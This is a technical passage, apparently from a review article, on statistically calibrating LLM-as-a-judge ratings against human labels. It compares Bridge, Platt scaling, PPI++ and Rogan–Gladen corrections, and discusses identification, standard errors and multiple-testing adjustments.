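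Class-wise calibration error measures whether the probabilities match observed frequencies. If a method gives each of 100 answers a 30% chance of the top rating, people should give the top rating to about 30 of them. For each category, the researchers sorted the test items by predicted probability into ten equal groups and compared each group's average prediction with the actual share. They then averaged the differences over groups and categories. A perfectly calibrated method would still have an error of roughly 0.04 on BigGen Bench, because each group has only about 55 answers. A method that predicts the overall share of each rating for every answer would also have a low error, even though it cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

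All the fitted methods beat the raw probabilities on all three measures and both datasets. Neither form of Bridge did worse than logistic regression, and both were clearly better on BigGen Bench. The two forms performed about equally well.

Examples in the prompt helped only slightly. This test covered one judge, GPT-4o-mini, with one random split and at most 80 examples, but *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) found something similar on a related task, in which language models predicted the star ratings of product reviews and the sentiment of transcribed speech. With 20 to 100 labelled examples in the prompt, a model was nearly as accurate as with the paper's statistical correction, but its cross-entropy was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high. Examples may improve a model's choice of category without making its probabilities more realistic.

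### Why Bridge needs fewer labels

On a five-level scale, the ordered form of calibration-only Bridge has five parameters. The logistic regression has 24, an intercept and five coefficients for each of four categories, but four are redundant because the judge's probabilities sum to 1. With only 20 labels, the remaining 20 free parameters mostly fit noise.

Wang, Wang and Halgamuge use a standard approximation for this cost. A model with $d$ free parameters, fitted to $n$ labels by maximum likelihood, has an expected cross-entropy on new data about $d/(2n)$ above the best that the model could achieve. Applied to the Bridge experiment, the rule gives:

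| | Free parameters | Cost with 20 labels | Cost with 320 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five ratings (BigGen Bench)** | | | |
| Bridge, ordered | 5 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| Bridge, multinomial | 8 | 0.200 | 0.013 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.500 | 0.031 |
| **Three outcomes (Chatbot Arena)** | | | |
| Bridge, ordered | 3 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Bridge, multinomial | 4 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 0.150 | 0.009 |

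The values for 20 labels are rough, because the approximation is meant for larger samples and penalties on large coefficients would lower them. They are still substantial compared with 1.61, the cross-entropy of giving all five ratings equal probability. With 20 labels, the difference between logistic regression and ordered Bridge is five times as large on BigGen Bench as on Chatbot Arena, which probably explains much of why Bridge's advantage was clearest on BigGen Bench.

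Bridge also starts from a better scale, using log-odds instead of probabilities. Suppose a judge with two options gives one answer a 0.99 chance of being acceptable and another 0.999, which are log-odds of 4.6 and 6.9. If the judge is overconfident and the right correction is to halve its log-odds, the corrected probabilities are 0.91 and 0.97. Bridge can make this correction with its slope. The logistic regression takes 0.99 and 0.999 as inputs, and because they are so close, its predictions for the two answers will be almost the same.

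A related advantage is that Bridge can leave a good judge's probabilities nearly unchanged. When the slope is 1 and the human cutoffs equal the judge's, it returns the ordered logit's approximation of those probabilities. In the experiments, the average error of this approximation was below 0.04 for every judge. The logistic regression cannot return its inputs exactly with any choice of coefficients.

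Wang, Wang and Halgamuge's results show how the best correction depends on the number of labels. The table gives the cross-entropy for one model, Qwen2.5 7B, predicting ratings from one to five stars:

| Correction | Music, 20 labels | Music, 200 labels | Software, 20 labels | Software, 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
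| Ordinal regression | 0.79 | 0.45 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.98 | 0.45 | 1.31 | 0.66 |
| CORDIAL | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Temperature scaling divides all the model's log-odds by one number, which makes the model less confident without changing its most probable rating. With 20 labels, fitting this number helped more than ordinal regression did. The model was overconfident, since its most probable rating had an average probability above 0.9 but was correct for only 66% to 75% of the reviews. Much of the improvement over raw probabilities in the Bridge experiment may also come from reducing overconfidence, which Bridge does through its slope.

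Dirichlet calibration is a multinomial logistic regression on the log probabilities, with 30 parameters. It was the worst of the corrections with 20 labels and among the best with 200. The ordinal regression here is more flexible than calibration-only Bridge because it has a coefficient for each option's score. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge did not test calibration-only Bridge. CORDIAL combines several simple corrections, including ordinal regression and a set of five-parameter adjustments for offset, stretch and overconfidence. It had the lowest cross-entropy of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings with 5 to 100 labels, so Bridge may not be the best choice for someone who only wants predictions from a few labels.

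Flexible methods catch up as the number of labels grows. If the best possible logistic regression were better than the best possible ordered Bridge by 0.02, the rule implies that it would overtake Bridge at about $(20-5)/(2 \times 0.02) = 375$ labels, but the Bridge experiment stopped at 320. In the CORDIAL experiments, Dirichlet calibration first took a clear lead at between 500 and 2,000 labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found the same pattern with other methods. A simple linear correction matched the human distribution better than a neural network did with 100 human labels, but the neural network did better on every measure with 1,500.

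### With two categories, Bridge is Platt scaling

Platt scaling is a standard way to turn a classifier's score $s$ into a probability. It fits a logistic regression with the score as the only predictor, so the probability is $\sigma(a + bs)$. When people and the judge have only two options, calibration-only Bridge predicts

$$
P(Y^h = 1) = \sigma(b Z^l - \alpha_1),
$$

where $Z^l$ is the log-odds of the judge's higher option. This is exactly Platt scaling applied to the judge's log-odds, with $a = -\alpha_1$.

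Calibration-only Bridge therefore has no advantage over Platt scaling for accept-or-reject judgments or pairwise choices without ties. It can extend the same correction to more categories, with one more cutoff for each one added, by assuming that the categories are ordered and that one slope applies to all of them.

Few corrections outperform Platt scaling when labels are scarce. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) compared several corrections for the combined verdicts of a panel of judges and found Platt scaling the most robust default. Isotonic regression, which fits any rising step function, overfitted when the panel's scores took only a few distinct values. Beta calibration, which has three parameters, did better on one benchmark but needed a penalty to prevent overfitting.

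### Rescaling changes little about the order

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 corrections on five datasets with five-level human ratings, including BigGen Bench. Some of the judges, such as GPT-5 and Kimi K3, were newer than those in the Bridge experiment. Fourteen of the corrections improved significantly on the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction. Many of the corrections cannot reorder answers, and the others did not change the median.

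Calibration-only Bridge has the same limit, but it can still raise accuracy by moving the cutoffs. If a judge rarely assigns the highest probability to a tie but users often declare one, moving the cutoffs apart lets the model predict ties for evenly matched pairs. This makes more predictions correct without changing the order of the pairs.

The best correction also depends on whether a developer wants to predict individual ratings or their overall distribution. Subasic and colleagues favour quantile matching, which replaces a judge's score at, say, the 30th percentile of its scores with the human rating at the 30th percentile of human ratings. This reproduces the spread of human ratings even if the judge is poor at identifying which answers humans rate higher. With a poor judge, a regression moves every prediction towards the average, which reduces the typical error but makes the predictions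 vary less than real ratings. Developers who use Bridge can avoid this loss of variation by adding up its predicted probabilities for each rating across all answers instead of counting the most likely ratings.

When Maia Polo and colleagues added covariates, cross-entropy improved further on both datasets, and accuracy improved mainly on Chatbot Arena. These gains were smaller than those from rescaling alone, even though some gap coefficients, such as length, were clearly different from zero.

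A feature can matter a lot for a few answers but very little on average. With Selene-1-Mini as the judge, the covariates greatly changed the predicted preference for some Chatbot Arena pairs, but most of the improvement over the raw judge did not depend on them. Covariates also require more labels. The BigGen Bench analysis uses 31, which by the $d/(2n)$ rule would add about 0.05 to the cross-entropy at 320 labels. That could easily cancel their benefit. A developer with a few hundred labels might do better with one or two features chosen in advance.

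### When only an average matters

Many evaluations need only one number, such as the share of a model's answers that people would accept, or its win rate against another model. A developer can estimate that number without predicting the human label for any particular answer.

The judge's own average is biased in a predictable direction. Its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts an answer that people accept, and its specificity is the probability that it rejects an answer that people reject. In an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If people would accept a share $\theta$ of the answers, the judge accepts

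$$
p = 0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta) = 0.3 + 0.6\,\theta.
$$

The LLM judge accepts 36% of answers when people would accept 10%, and 84% when people would accept 90%. Its scores are too high for weak models and too low for very strong ones, and a 10-point difference between two models shrinks to 6 points.

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

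$$
\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{\hat p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.
$$

The denominator is known as Youden's $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, measures how far the judge's average exceeds the human average on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the unlabelled answers. It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity.

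Suppose a model has written 1,000 answers and people label a random 100 of them. They accept 40. The judge accepts 36 of those 40 and 18 of the other 60, so its sensitivity is 0.9, its specificity is 0.7, and it accepts 54% of the labelled answers. It accepts 540 of the 900 unlabelled answers, or 60%. The two corrections give

$$
\hat\theta_{RG} = \frac{0.60 + 0.70 - 1}{0.90 + 0.70 - 1} = 0.50, \qquad
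\hat\theta_{PPI} = 0.60 - (0.54 - 0.40) = 0.46.
$$

Both have the form

$$
\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{lab}}),
$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share that people accept among the labelled answers, and $\hat p$ and $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ are the judge's acceptance rates on the unlabelled and labelled answers. PPI sets $\lambda = 1$ and Rogan–Gladen sets $\lambda = 1/J$. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that gives the smallest variance. The standard errors below come from the formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, for a true share of 0.43:

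| Method | $\lambda$ | Estimated share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| PPI++ | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.041 |
| PPI | 1 | 0.46 | 0.047 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 0.50 | 0.072 |

The judge accepted 6 percentage points more of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones. When the answers to label are chosen at random, a difference of that size could easily be chance, so PPI++ adds only about half of it to the human estimate. Rogan–Gladen magnifies it to 10 points. In this example, PPI++ is about as precise as 148 human labels without a judge, while Rogan–Gladen is less precise than the 100 human labels alone.

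Chen and colleagues proved that this ranking holds generally for two-category labels. With large random samples, PPI++ has the smallest variance that any standard estimator can achieve, PPI's is larger, and Rogan–Gladen's is the largest unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena win rates for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each pairing. The 90% confidence intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 for PPI and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

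Even with PPI++, the judges seem to have added no useful precision over the usual interval from 41 to 49 human labels alone, which would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The estimated $J$ of the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. At $J = 0.14$, even a very large number of judgments would reduce the variance by only about 2%.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Rogan–Gladen. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the Rogan–Gladen estimate can be more precise than one from the same number of human labels only if both are above about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

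They still prefer Rogan–Gladen because it remains valid when the labelled answers come from a different source. In the example, the 100 labelled answers might come from an older model whose true acceptance rate is 40%. Given its sensitivity and specificity, the judge would accept 54% of those answers, and it would accept 60% of the answers under evaluation if their true rate were 50%. Rogan–Gladen's estimate of 0.50 is then correct, and the PPI estimate of 0.46 is too low. PPI++ is better when the developer has labelled a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Reusing old labels requires Rogan–Gladen and the assumption that the judge's error rates have not changed.

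### Comparing models when the judge's error rates differ

That assumption often fails when the answers come from different models. Suppose people accept 50% of model A's answers and 55% of model B's. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and 0.85 for B, perhaps because A's wrong answers sound more convincing. It accepts 60% of A's answers and 56% of B's, so the raw scores put the models in the wrong order. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 50% and 44%, which increases A's false lead from about 4 points to 6.

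Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions whose answer key took the place of human labels. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when the judge was Mistral Large:

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
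| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge's $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Assuming the same error rates for both models made Gemma appear 33 points behind when it was modestly ahead, and the interval was far from the true value. Estimating the rates separately removed this false confidence, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, and the interval missed the true value.

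Fiedler recommends that evaluators report $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, $\Delta J$, before they share error rates. A large difference is a good reason not to share them, but sharing can be unsafe even when the difference is small. In mathematics, the interval for $\Delta J$ included zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead even though the models were almost equal. Checking $\Delta J$ also removes most of the savings from sharing, because estimating $J$ for each model requires labels for each model.

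### What these corrections cannot explain

Rogan–Gladen summarises a judge's mistakes in two error rates, and PPI in one average difference. Neither shows which features of the answers cause the mistakes. In the biology comparison, the error rates show that the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, but the reason could be their length, tone or the kind of mistakes they contain. A developer who wants to improve the judge's prompt, or predict how the judge will treat a new model's answers, needs to know which features matter, and Bridge's gap coefficients address this question directly.

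Bridge makes stronger assumptions than PPI++. The PPI++ estimate is right on average however bad the judge is, as long as the labels are chosen at random and $\lambda$ is fixed. Bridge's gap coefficients depend on the linear equation between the two latent scores and on the choice of covariates.

A developer can use both. Chen and colleagues describe a more general estimator that predicts the human label for every answer, averages the predictions, and then adds the average prediction error on the labelled answers. Bridge could supply the predictions. If the labelled answers are a random sample, a wrong model would make the average less precise but would not bias it in large samples. The ordinal scale is a reason to do this, because in Chen and colleagues' simulations with three-level judge ratings, PPI++ gave wider intervals than a method that estimated a separate average quality for each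 rating, unless those averages were evenly spaced.

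## What human labels identify, and how precisely

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. More human labels make the estimate of an identified coefficient more precise, but they cannot determine an unidentified one. Bridge's slope and gap coefficients are identified only if the analyst fixes two conventions and accepts several assumptions.

| Fixed or assumed | What goes wrong without it |
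|---|---|
| A zero point for the latent scales | Adding the same constant to every score and cutoff changes no probability, so many solutions fit equally well |
| A unit for the latent scales | Doubling the scores, the cutoffs and the noise changes no probability either |
| A judge whose ratings track human ratings | The formula for the gap coefficients divides by a number close to zero |
| Covariates that are not exact functions of the judge's score or of each other | The regression cannot divide an effect between them |
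| A linear link with no judge noise | Curvature or noise in the judge's scores can look like a gap |
| No important feature left out | The measured features pick up the effect of the missing one |
| Human labels as the reference | Nothing defines the gap |

The zero point and the unit are conventions, so any choice is as good as another. The last row is a precondition, and the remaining rows are claims about the judge and the data. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), developers who correct a judge often report a coefficient as an estimate when their data could not determine it.

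### Why general leniency does not appear in the gap coefficients

Bridge sets the judge's first cutoff to zero, but other conventions would also work. Inlow and Cong explain in *Fitting ordered logistic and probit models with constraints* that the ordered regression commands in the statistics package Stata omit the constant term, and that an equivalent version includes a constant and fixes the first cutoff instead. An analyst cannot leave both the constant and the first cutoff free, because raising the constant and all the cutoffs by one unit leaves every probability unchanged.

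For the same reason, a judge that is generous to every answer has the same gap coefficients as one that is not. Suppose a developer rewrites a judge's prompt and its latent score rises by one unit for every answer. In the earlier worked example, the regression coefficients were $b = 0.5$ on $Z^l$ and $c = 0.25$ on length, and the human cutoffs were −0.5 and 1. The human labels have not changed, so the regression offsets the higher scores by raising both human cutoffs by 0.5, to 0 and 1.5:

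$$
\alpha_k - bZ^l - cX = (\alpha_k + b) - b(Z^l + 1) - cX.
$$

The slope is still 2, the gap coefficient for length is still −0.5, and the predictions for people are the same. Adding a covariate for generosity would not help, because it would have the same value for every answer and its effect would be indistinguishable from a shift in the cutoffs.

The analyst can still find leniency by comparing the two sets of cutoffs. For an answer with average covariates, people are evenly split on whether it deserves a rating of $k$ or more when the judge's latent score is $\beta\alpha_k$, and the judge is evenly split when that score is $\eta_k$. Before the new prompt, the values of $\beta\alpha_k$ were −1 and 2, and the judge's cutoffs were 0 and 2. The judge therefore agreed with people at the upper boundary but was stricter at the lower one, where it gave a rating of at least 1 only 27% of the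 time to answers on which people were evenly split. With the new prompt, the values of $\beta\alpha_k$ are 0 and 3, so the judge now agrees with people at the lower boundary and is more lenient at the upper one.

Because this judge's slope is not 1, its leniency varies with the human latent score, so no single number describes it. Under the old prompt, the judge gave ratings of 1 or higher less often than people did when the human latent score was below 0.5, and more often when that score was above 0.5.

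*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* lists severity, position bias and verbosity bias as errors that no amount of data can remove. Bridge represents verbosity bias with a gap coefficient, while the cutoffs absorb severity. The cutoffs also absorb a constant preference for whichever answer comes first, unless the analyst varies the order and includes it as a covariate.

Varying the order is not always enough to identify its effect when the answers' scores are also unknown. *DIAL* (2026) estimates a separate order effect for each judge and proves that this effect can be separated from the scores exactly when the order variable is not a linear combination of the columns recording which answers were compared. For example, if one group of answers always came first and another always came second, higher scores for the first group and a preference for the first position would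 explain the choices equally well. Showing some of the pairs in both orders removes the ambiguity.

### Comparing gap coefficients between judges

Logistic regression fixes the noise variance at 3.29, as Mood explains in *Logistic Regression* (2010), so every coefficient measures an effect relative to the unexplained variation. Gap coefficients are relative to the noise in the judge's own ratings, so other things equal, they will be large for a judge whose ratings hardly vary from one draw to the next.

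The results for two OpenAI judges on Chatbot Arena show why this matters:

| Gap coefficient | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text length | −2.05 | −0.54 | 3.8 |
| Creativity and engagement | −1.27 | −0.32 | 4.0 |
| Bold text | 0.74 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

The coefficients for the gap between judge and human preferences are three to four times as large for GPT-4.1-nano as for GPT-4.1 on all three features, which could reflect a difference in units. Such a difference would multiply all of a judge's coefficients by the same factor, and these ratios are not far from that pattern. Comparisons within one judge do not depend on the unit, and on these the two models look much alike: the gap for creativity is 62% as large as the gap for length with GPT-4.1-nano and 59% with GPT-4.1. Maia Polo and colleagues list the gap coefficients without the slopes, so readers cannot convert them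 to a common unit.

Gap coefficients also grow in magnitude when a judge tracks human ratings poorly, because $\gamma = -c/b$ and such a judge has a small $b$. For example, if two judges both have $c = 0.25$ for length, but $b$ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, their gap coefficients are −0.5 and −2.5. The second estimate is also far less certain. With a standard error of 0.05 on $b$, and treating $c$ as known, the 95% range for the gap runs from −0.42 to −0.62 for the first judge and from about −1.3 to −125 for the second. The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same weakness because it divides by Youden's $J$, which Fiedler proposes as a warning sign for unreliable estimates. In Bridge, an analyst can check how many standard errors $b$ is from zero.

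Dividing by the slope puts both gaps on the human latent scale, where each is −0.25 ($\gamma/\beta = -c$). A change in probability is easier to understand. Maia Polo and colleagues define the partial effect of a covariate as the change in the predicted probability of a human rating when the covariate rises slightly and the judge's latent score stays fixed. For the top rating it is

$$
\sigma'(\alpha_K - Z^h)\left(-\frac{\gamma}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma'(x) = \sigma(x)\,(1-\sigma(x)).
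$$

In the worked example, the human latent score was at the top cutoff, where $\sigma'$ is 0.25. The partial effect is $0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 6 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. The effect is smaller for answers far from the cutoff, so analysts usually average it over all answers.

Even $\gamma/\beta$ is not perfectly comparable between judges. Mood showed that omitting a variable from a logistic regression shrinks the other coefficients, even when that variable is unrelated to the ones included. In simulations with a true coefficient of 1, the average estimate fell to 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61 as the omitted variable's effect rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2. This happens because the omitted variable adds to the noise, and the regression scales its coefficients relative to the noise. In Bridge, an unrelated influence on human ratings would shrink $b$ and $c$ by about the same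 factor, which leaves $\gamma$ nearly unchanged but makes $\gamma/\beta$ too small. The effect should be about the same for two judges that predict human ratings equally well, but it may differ between a good judge and a poor one.

Comparisons between groups of answers have the same difficulty. Allison warned in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (1999) that they can be invalid when the groups differ in residual variation. For instance, people might agree more about code than about poems, which would make the gaps for code look larger. One remedy is a model that lets the noise vary between groups. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) describes one for survey answers from different cultures. Even in such a model, one group or the average across groups must set the unit.

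*On group comparisons with logistic regression models* argues the opposite, that these worries are usually misplaced. The first worry, about the unit, matters only if the researcher wants to study the unobserved continuous response, and in that case the solution is to measure it better. It does matter for Bridge, because Bridge's coefficients describe latent scores. Better measurement would mean collecting several human ratings for each answer. For most other purposes, it is safer to report changes in probability, and Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, describes a widespread shift in practice away from odds ratios.

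### Choosing the covariates

If a covariate were an exact copy of the judge's latent score, the regression could determine only the sum of the two coefficients. With a near copy, the regression can estimate each coefficient separately, but the standard errors are large.

Maia Polo and colleagues started with 47 features and grouped the highly correlated ones, which left 31 covariates for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena. Each covariate is its group's first principal component, the weighted average that captures the most variation. "Text length", for example, combines the numbers of words, characters, sentences and distinct words.

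Their grouping treats features with a strong negative correlation as far apart, so near opposites can remain as separate covariates. For example, one BigGen Bench covariate measures how easy an answer is to read, and another measures the years of schooling needed to read it. Llama 3.1 8B has positive gap coefficients for both, 0.45 and 0.27, which would suggest that it favours both easier and harder text. Neither coefficient is significant after the correction for multiple tests, and interpreting either one alone would be a mistake.

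Some of the covariates are ratings by GPT-4o-mini, which is also one of the six judges. It rated each answer on ten qualities, such as creativity and coherence. The gap for creativity is therefore estimated using GPT-4o-mini's ratings, and human ratings of creativity might give a different result.

The analyst also needs to choose the covariates without looking at how they relate to the human labels. Someone who tries fifty features and reports the one with the largest gap will often report noise. Grouping features by their correlations with each other doesn't cause this problem because it uses only the features.

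Omitting a feature can distort the estimated gaps for the others. For example, a judge might treat length as people do but undervalue completeness, with a gap of −0.6 per standard deviation. If the analyst measures only length, and its correlation with completeness is 0.5, length will appear to have a gap of about $-0.6 \times 0.5 = -0.3$, assuming that completeness has no further relation to the judge's score. The length coefficient would still help predict human ratings, but a developer who told the judge to value length more would be correcting the wrong feature.

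Curvature can have a similar effect. A judge might separate poor answers from average ones well but barely separate good answers from excellent ones. Its latent scores would then understate the quality of the best answers. If those answers tend to be long, the regression will give length a positive coefficient, and the judge will seem to undervalue length.

Maia Polo and colleagues simulated one kind of curvature by adding the square of the covariate term to the judge's latent score. With the squared term at full strength, the average error was 0.011 in the gap coefficients, whose true values were 1, and 0.96 in the slope. The simulation is limited evidence that the gap coefficients are reliable, because its covariates were unrelated to the human latent score. Real features such as length are often correlated with quality, and then noise in the judge can also create an apparent gap.

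### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

Maia Polo and colleagues proved that Bridge's estimates are asymptotically normal. With many human labels, the estimates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve centred on the true values, and its width would shrink with the square root of the number of labels. Four times as many labels would halve the typical error. In symbols, with $\theta$ standing for the human cutoffs, slope and gap coefficients together,

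$$
\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta - \theta) \;\to\; N\!\left(0,\; \mathcal{I}^{-1}\right).
$$

The Fisher information $\mathcal{I}$ measures how sharply the fit to the human labels worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. A sharp drop means that the labels rule out most alternatives, so the standard errors are small. Each gap coefficient then has a 95% confidence interval and a p-value:

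$$
\hat\gamma_j \pm 1.96\,\text{SE}_j, \qquad p = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat\gamma_j|}{\text{SE}_j}\right),
$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An estimate of −0.5 with a standard error of 0.2 has an interval from −0.89 to −0.11 and a p-value of 0.012. If the true gap were zero and the model were correct, an estimate this far from zero would occur in 1.2% of samples.

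The formulas are less reliable for a poor judge, because uncertainty about $b$ carries over to every gap coefficient. Suppose $c$ is 4 standard errors from zero, $b$ is 3, and their errors are uncorrelated. The gap coefficient $\gamma$ is then only $4 \times 3/\sqrt{4^2+3^2} = 2.4$ standard errors from zero. Its p-value is 0.016, while the p-value for $c$ is 0.00006. Since $\gamma$ is zero exactly when $c$ is zero, we can test whether $\gamma$ is zero by testing $c$, which avoids the division.

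Detecting gaps takes far more labels than recalibrating a judge. Maia Polo and colleagues repeated their analysis on random parts of the data and counted how many of the gaps that were significant at the 10% level in the full dataset remained so:

| Share of data | BigGen Bench, gaps found again | Chatbot Arena, gaps found again |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 8% |
| 25% | 23% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 46% |
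| 75% | 79% | 69% |

Ten per cent of the data is roughly 280 labels on BigGen Bench and 500 on Chatbot Arena. If a study of that size finds no gap, that is weak evidence that none exists. False positives were also common in some of the smaller samples. With half of the Chatbot Arena data, only 61% of the gaps that appeared significant were significant in the full dataset.

### Four answers to each prompt

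The theorem requires independent observations, but the 2,780 BigGen Bench answers come from 695 prompts, with four answers to each. If raters are unusually harsh about one prompt, perhaps because its rubric is strict, all four ratings will be lower than the model predicts. The four answers then provide less information than four answers to different prompts would.

A standard approximation shows how much this could matter. With four answers per prompt, the variance of a coefficient is larger than the usual formula implies by a factor of about

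$$
1 + (4-1)\,\rho_X\,\rho_e,
$$

where $\rho_X$ is the correlation of the covariate between answers to the same prompt and $\rho_e$ is the correlation of the unexplained parts of their human ratings. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, the variance is 1.54 times as large and the standard error 1.24 times. The p-value of 0.012 in the example rises to 0.044.

Maia Polo and colleagues calculate standard errors as if every answer were independent, so some of the weaker BigGen Bench results may look more certain than they are. Analysts can correct this by using clustered standard errors, or by resampling whole prompts and refitting the model each time. The Chatbot Arena sample is closer to independent because it has one pair of answers per query, although the same models appear in many of the pairs.

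### Fifty draws for each answer

When a judge's probabilities come from repeated sampling, the theorem also requires the number of draws per answer, $m$, to be much larger than the number of human-labelled answers, $n$, so that $n/m$ approaches zero. The open models were sampled 50 times per answer, so $n/m$ is about 56 for the 2,780 answers in BigGen Bench and about 100 for the 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Reducing the ratio to 0.1 on BigGen Bench would take 27,800 draws per answer, or 77 million judgments for each judge.

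An extended version of the theorem allows $n/m$ to approach any fixed number. The variance of the estimates is then approximately

$$
\frac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}^{-1}\left[V + \frac{n}{m}\,G\Sigma G^\top\right]\mathcal{I}^{-1}.
$$

The first term in the brackets, $V$, comes from the randomness of human labels and also appears in the basic theorem. The second comes from sampling the judge. $\Sigma$ measures the sampling errors in the judge's latent scores and cutoffs, and $G$ measures how strongly those errors affect the fit. Once multiplied by $1/n$, the second term is proportional to $1/m$, so collecting more human labels would not reduce it. The confidence interval formula omits this term, which would make the intervals for the open models too narrow.

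However, the extended theorem probably exaggerates the problem. Each answer has its own independent draws, so the sampling errors should mostly cancel across thousands of answers. In the proof, the average error has a variance proportional to $1/n$, but the final result omits this factor. Restoring it would reduce the weight on the second term from 56 to $1/m$, or 0.02.

Random errors in the judge's latent scores also make $b$ too small, and cancellation does not remove this effect. With fifty draws, a typical latent score has an error of about 0.3. This makes $b$ about 8% too small if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 among answers with the same covariates, and about 2% too small if the standard deviation is 2. An analyst can easily check for this bias by refitting the model with half of the draws and seeing whether the coefficients change.

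### Testing many covariates at once

Testing 37 covariates at a 10% significance level would produce 3.7 significant results on average even if there were no real gaps. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore adjust their p-values with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false.

The procedure sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$th with

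$$
\frac{i\,q}{M\,(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1M)},
$$

where $q$ is the false discovery rate that the analyst will accept. It finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit and reports that gap together with all those before it. With four covariates and $q = 0.05$, the limits are 0.006, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.200, the first two gaps count as discoveries. The third does not, although on its own it would pass the usual 5% test.

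The sum of fractions in the denominator makes the procedure valid no matter how the tests depend on one another, which is useful here because the covariates are correlated and all the tests use the same human labels. But with 37 covariates, the sum is about 4.2, so each limit is less than a quarter of the limit in the more common Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. If only one gap passes, its p-value must be about 0.0003 or lower.

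For GPT-4.1 on Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the number of gaps significant at the 10% level from seven to three. It removed four, about as many as chance alone would produce. On BigGen Bench the number fell from 15 to four, although chance alone would produce only about three among the 31 covariates. Most of the 11 discarded gaps are therefore probably real, unless having four answers per prompt made the p-values too small, which the correction cannot fix.

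### Association and cause

Maia Polo and colleagues observed the features of existing answers without changing them, and they describe their coefficients as associations, not causal effects. A negative gap for length does not show that adding a paragraph to an answer would lower the judge's score relative to people's. Long answers may come more often from certain models or in response to certain questions, and the judge may be reacting to something about them other than length.

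Finding the causal effect of bolding would require an experiment. A researcher could remove the bolding from a random half of the answers, without changing the words, and have both people and the judge rate all the answers. People need to rate the edited answers too because the edit may change their ratings, and the gap is only the part of the judge's reaction that the change in human ratings doesn't explain.

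The coefficients also don't show whether the judge or the human raters are wrong. A gap of −0.5 for length could mean that the judge underrates useful detail or that people overrate long answers. The gap also depends on who the raters are. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the creativity gap is larger on Chatbot Arena because many users go there to play with the models, while the judges had no instruction to reward creativity.

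Predicting human ratings does not require estimating causal effects, as long as new answers resemble the old ones. They can stop resembling them when a developer trains a model to score well on the corrected ratings. If the correction adds credit for length, the model may learn to write longer answers without the extra substance that long answers used to contain, and the correction will then overestimate how much people like them.

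## Planted biases and the gaps found on two benchmarks

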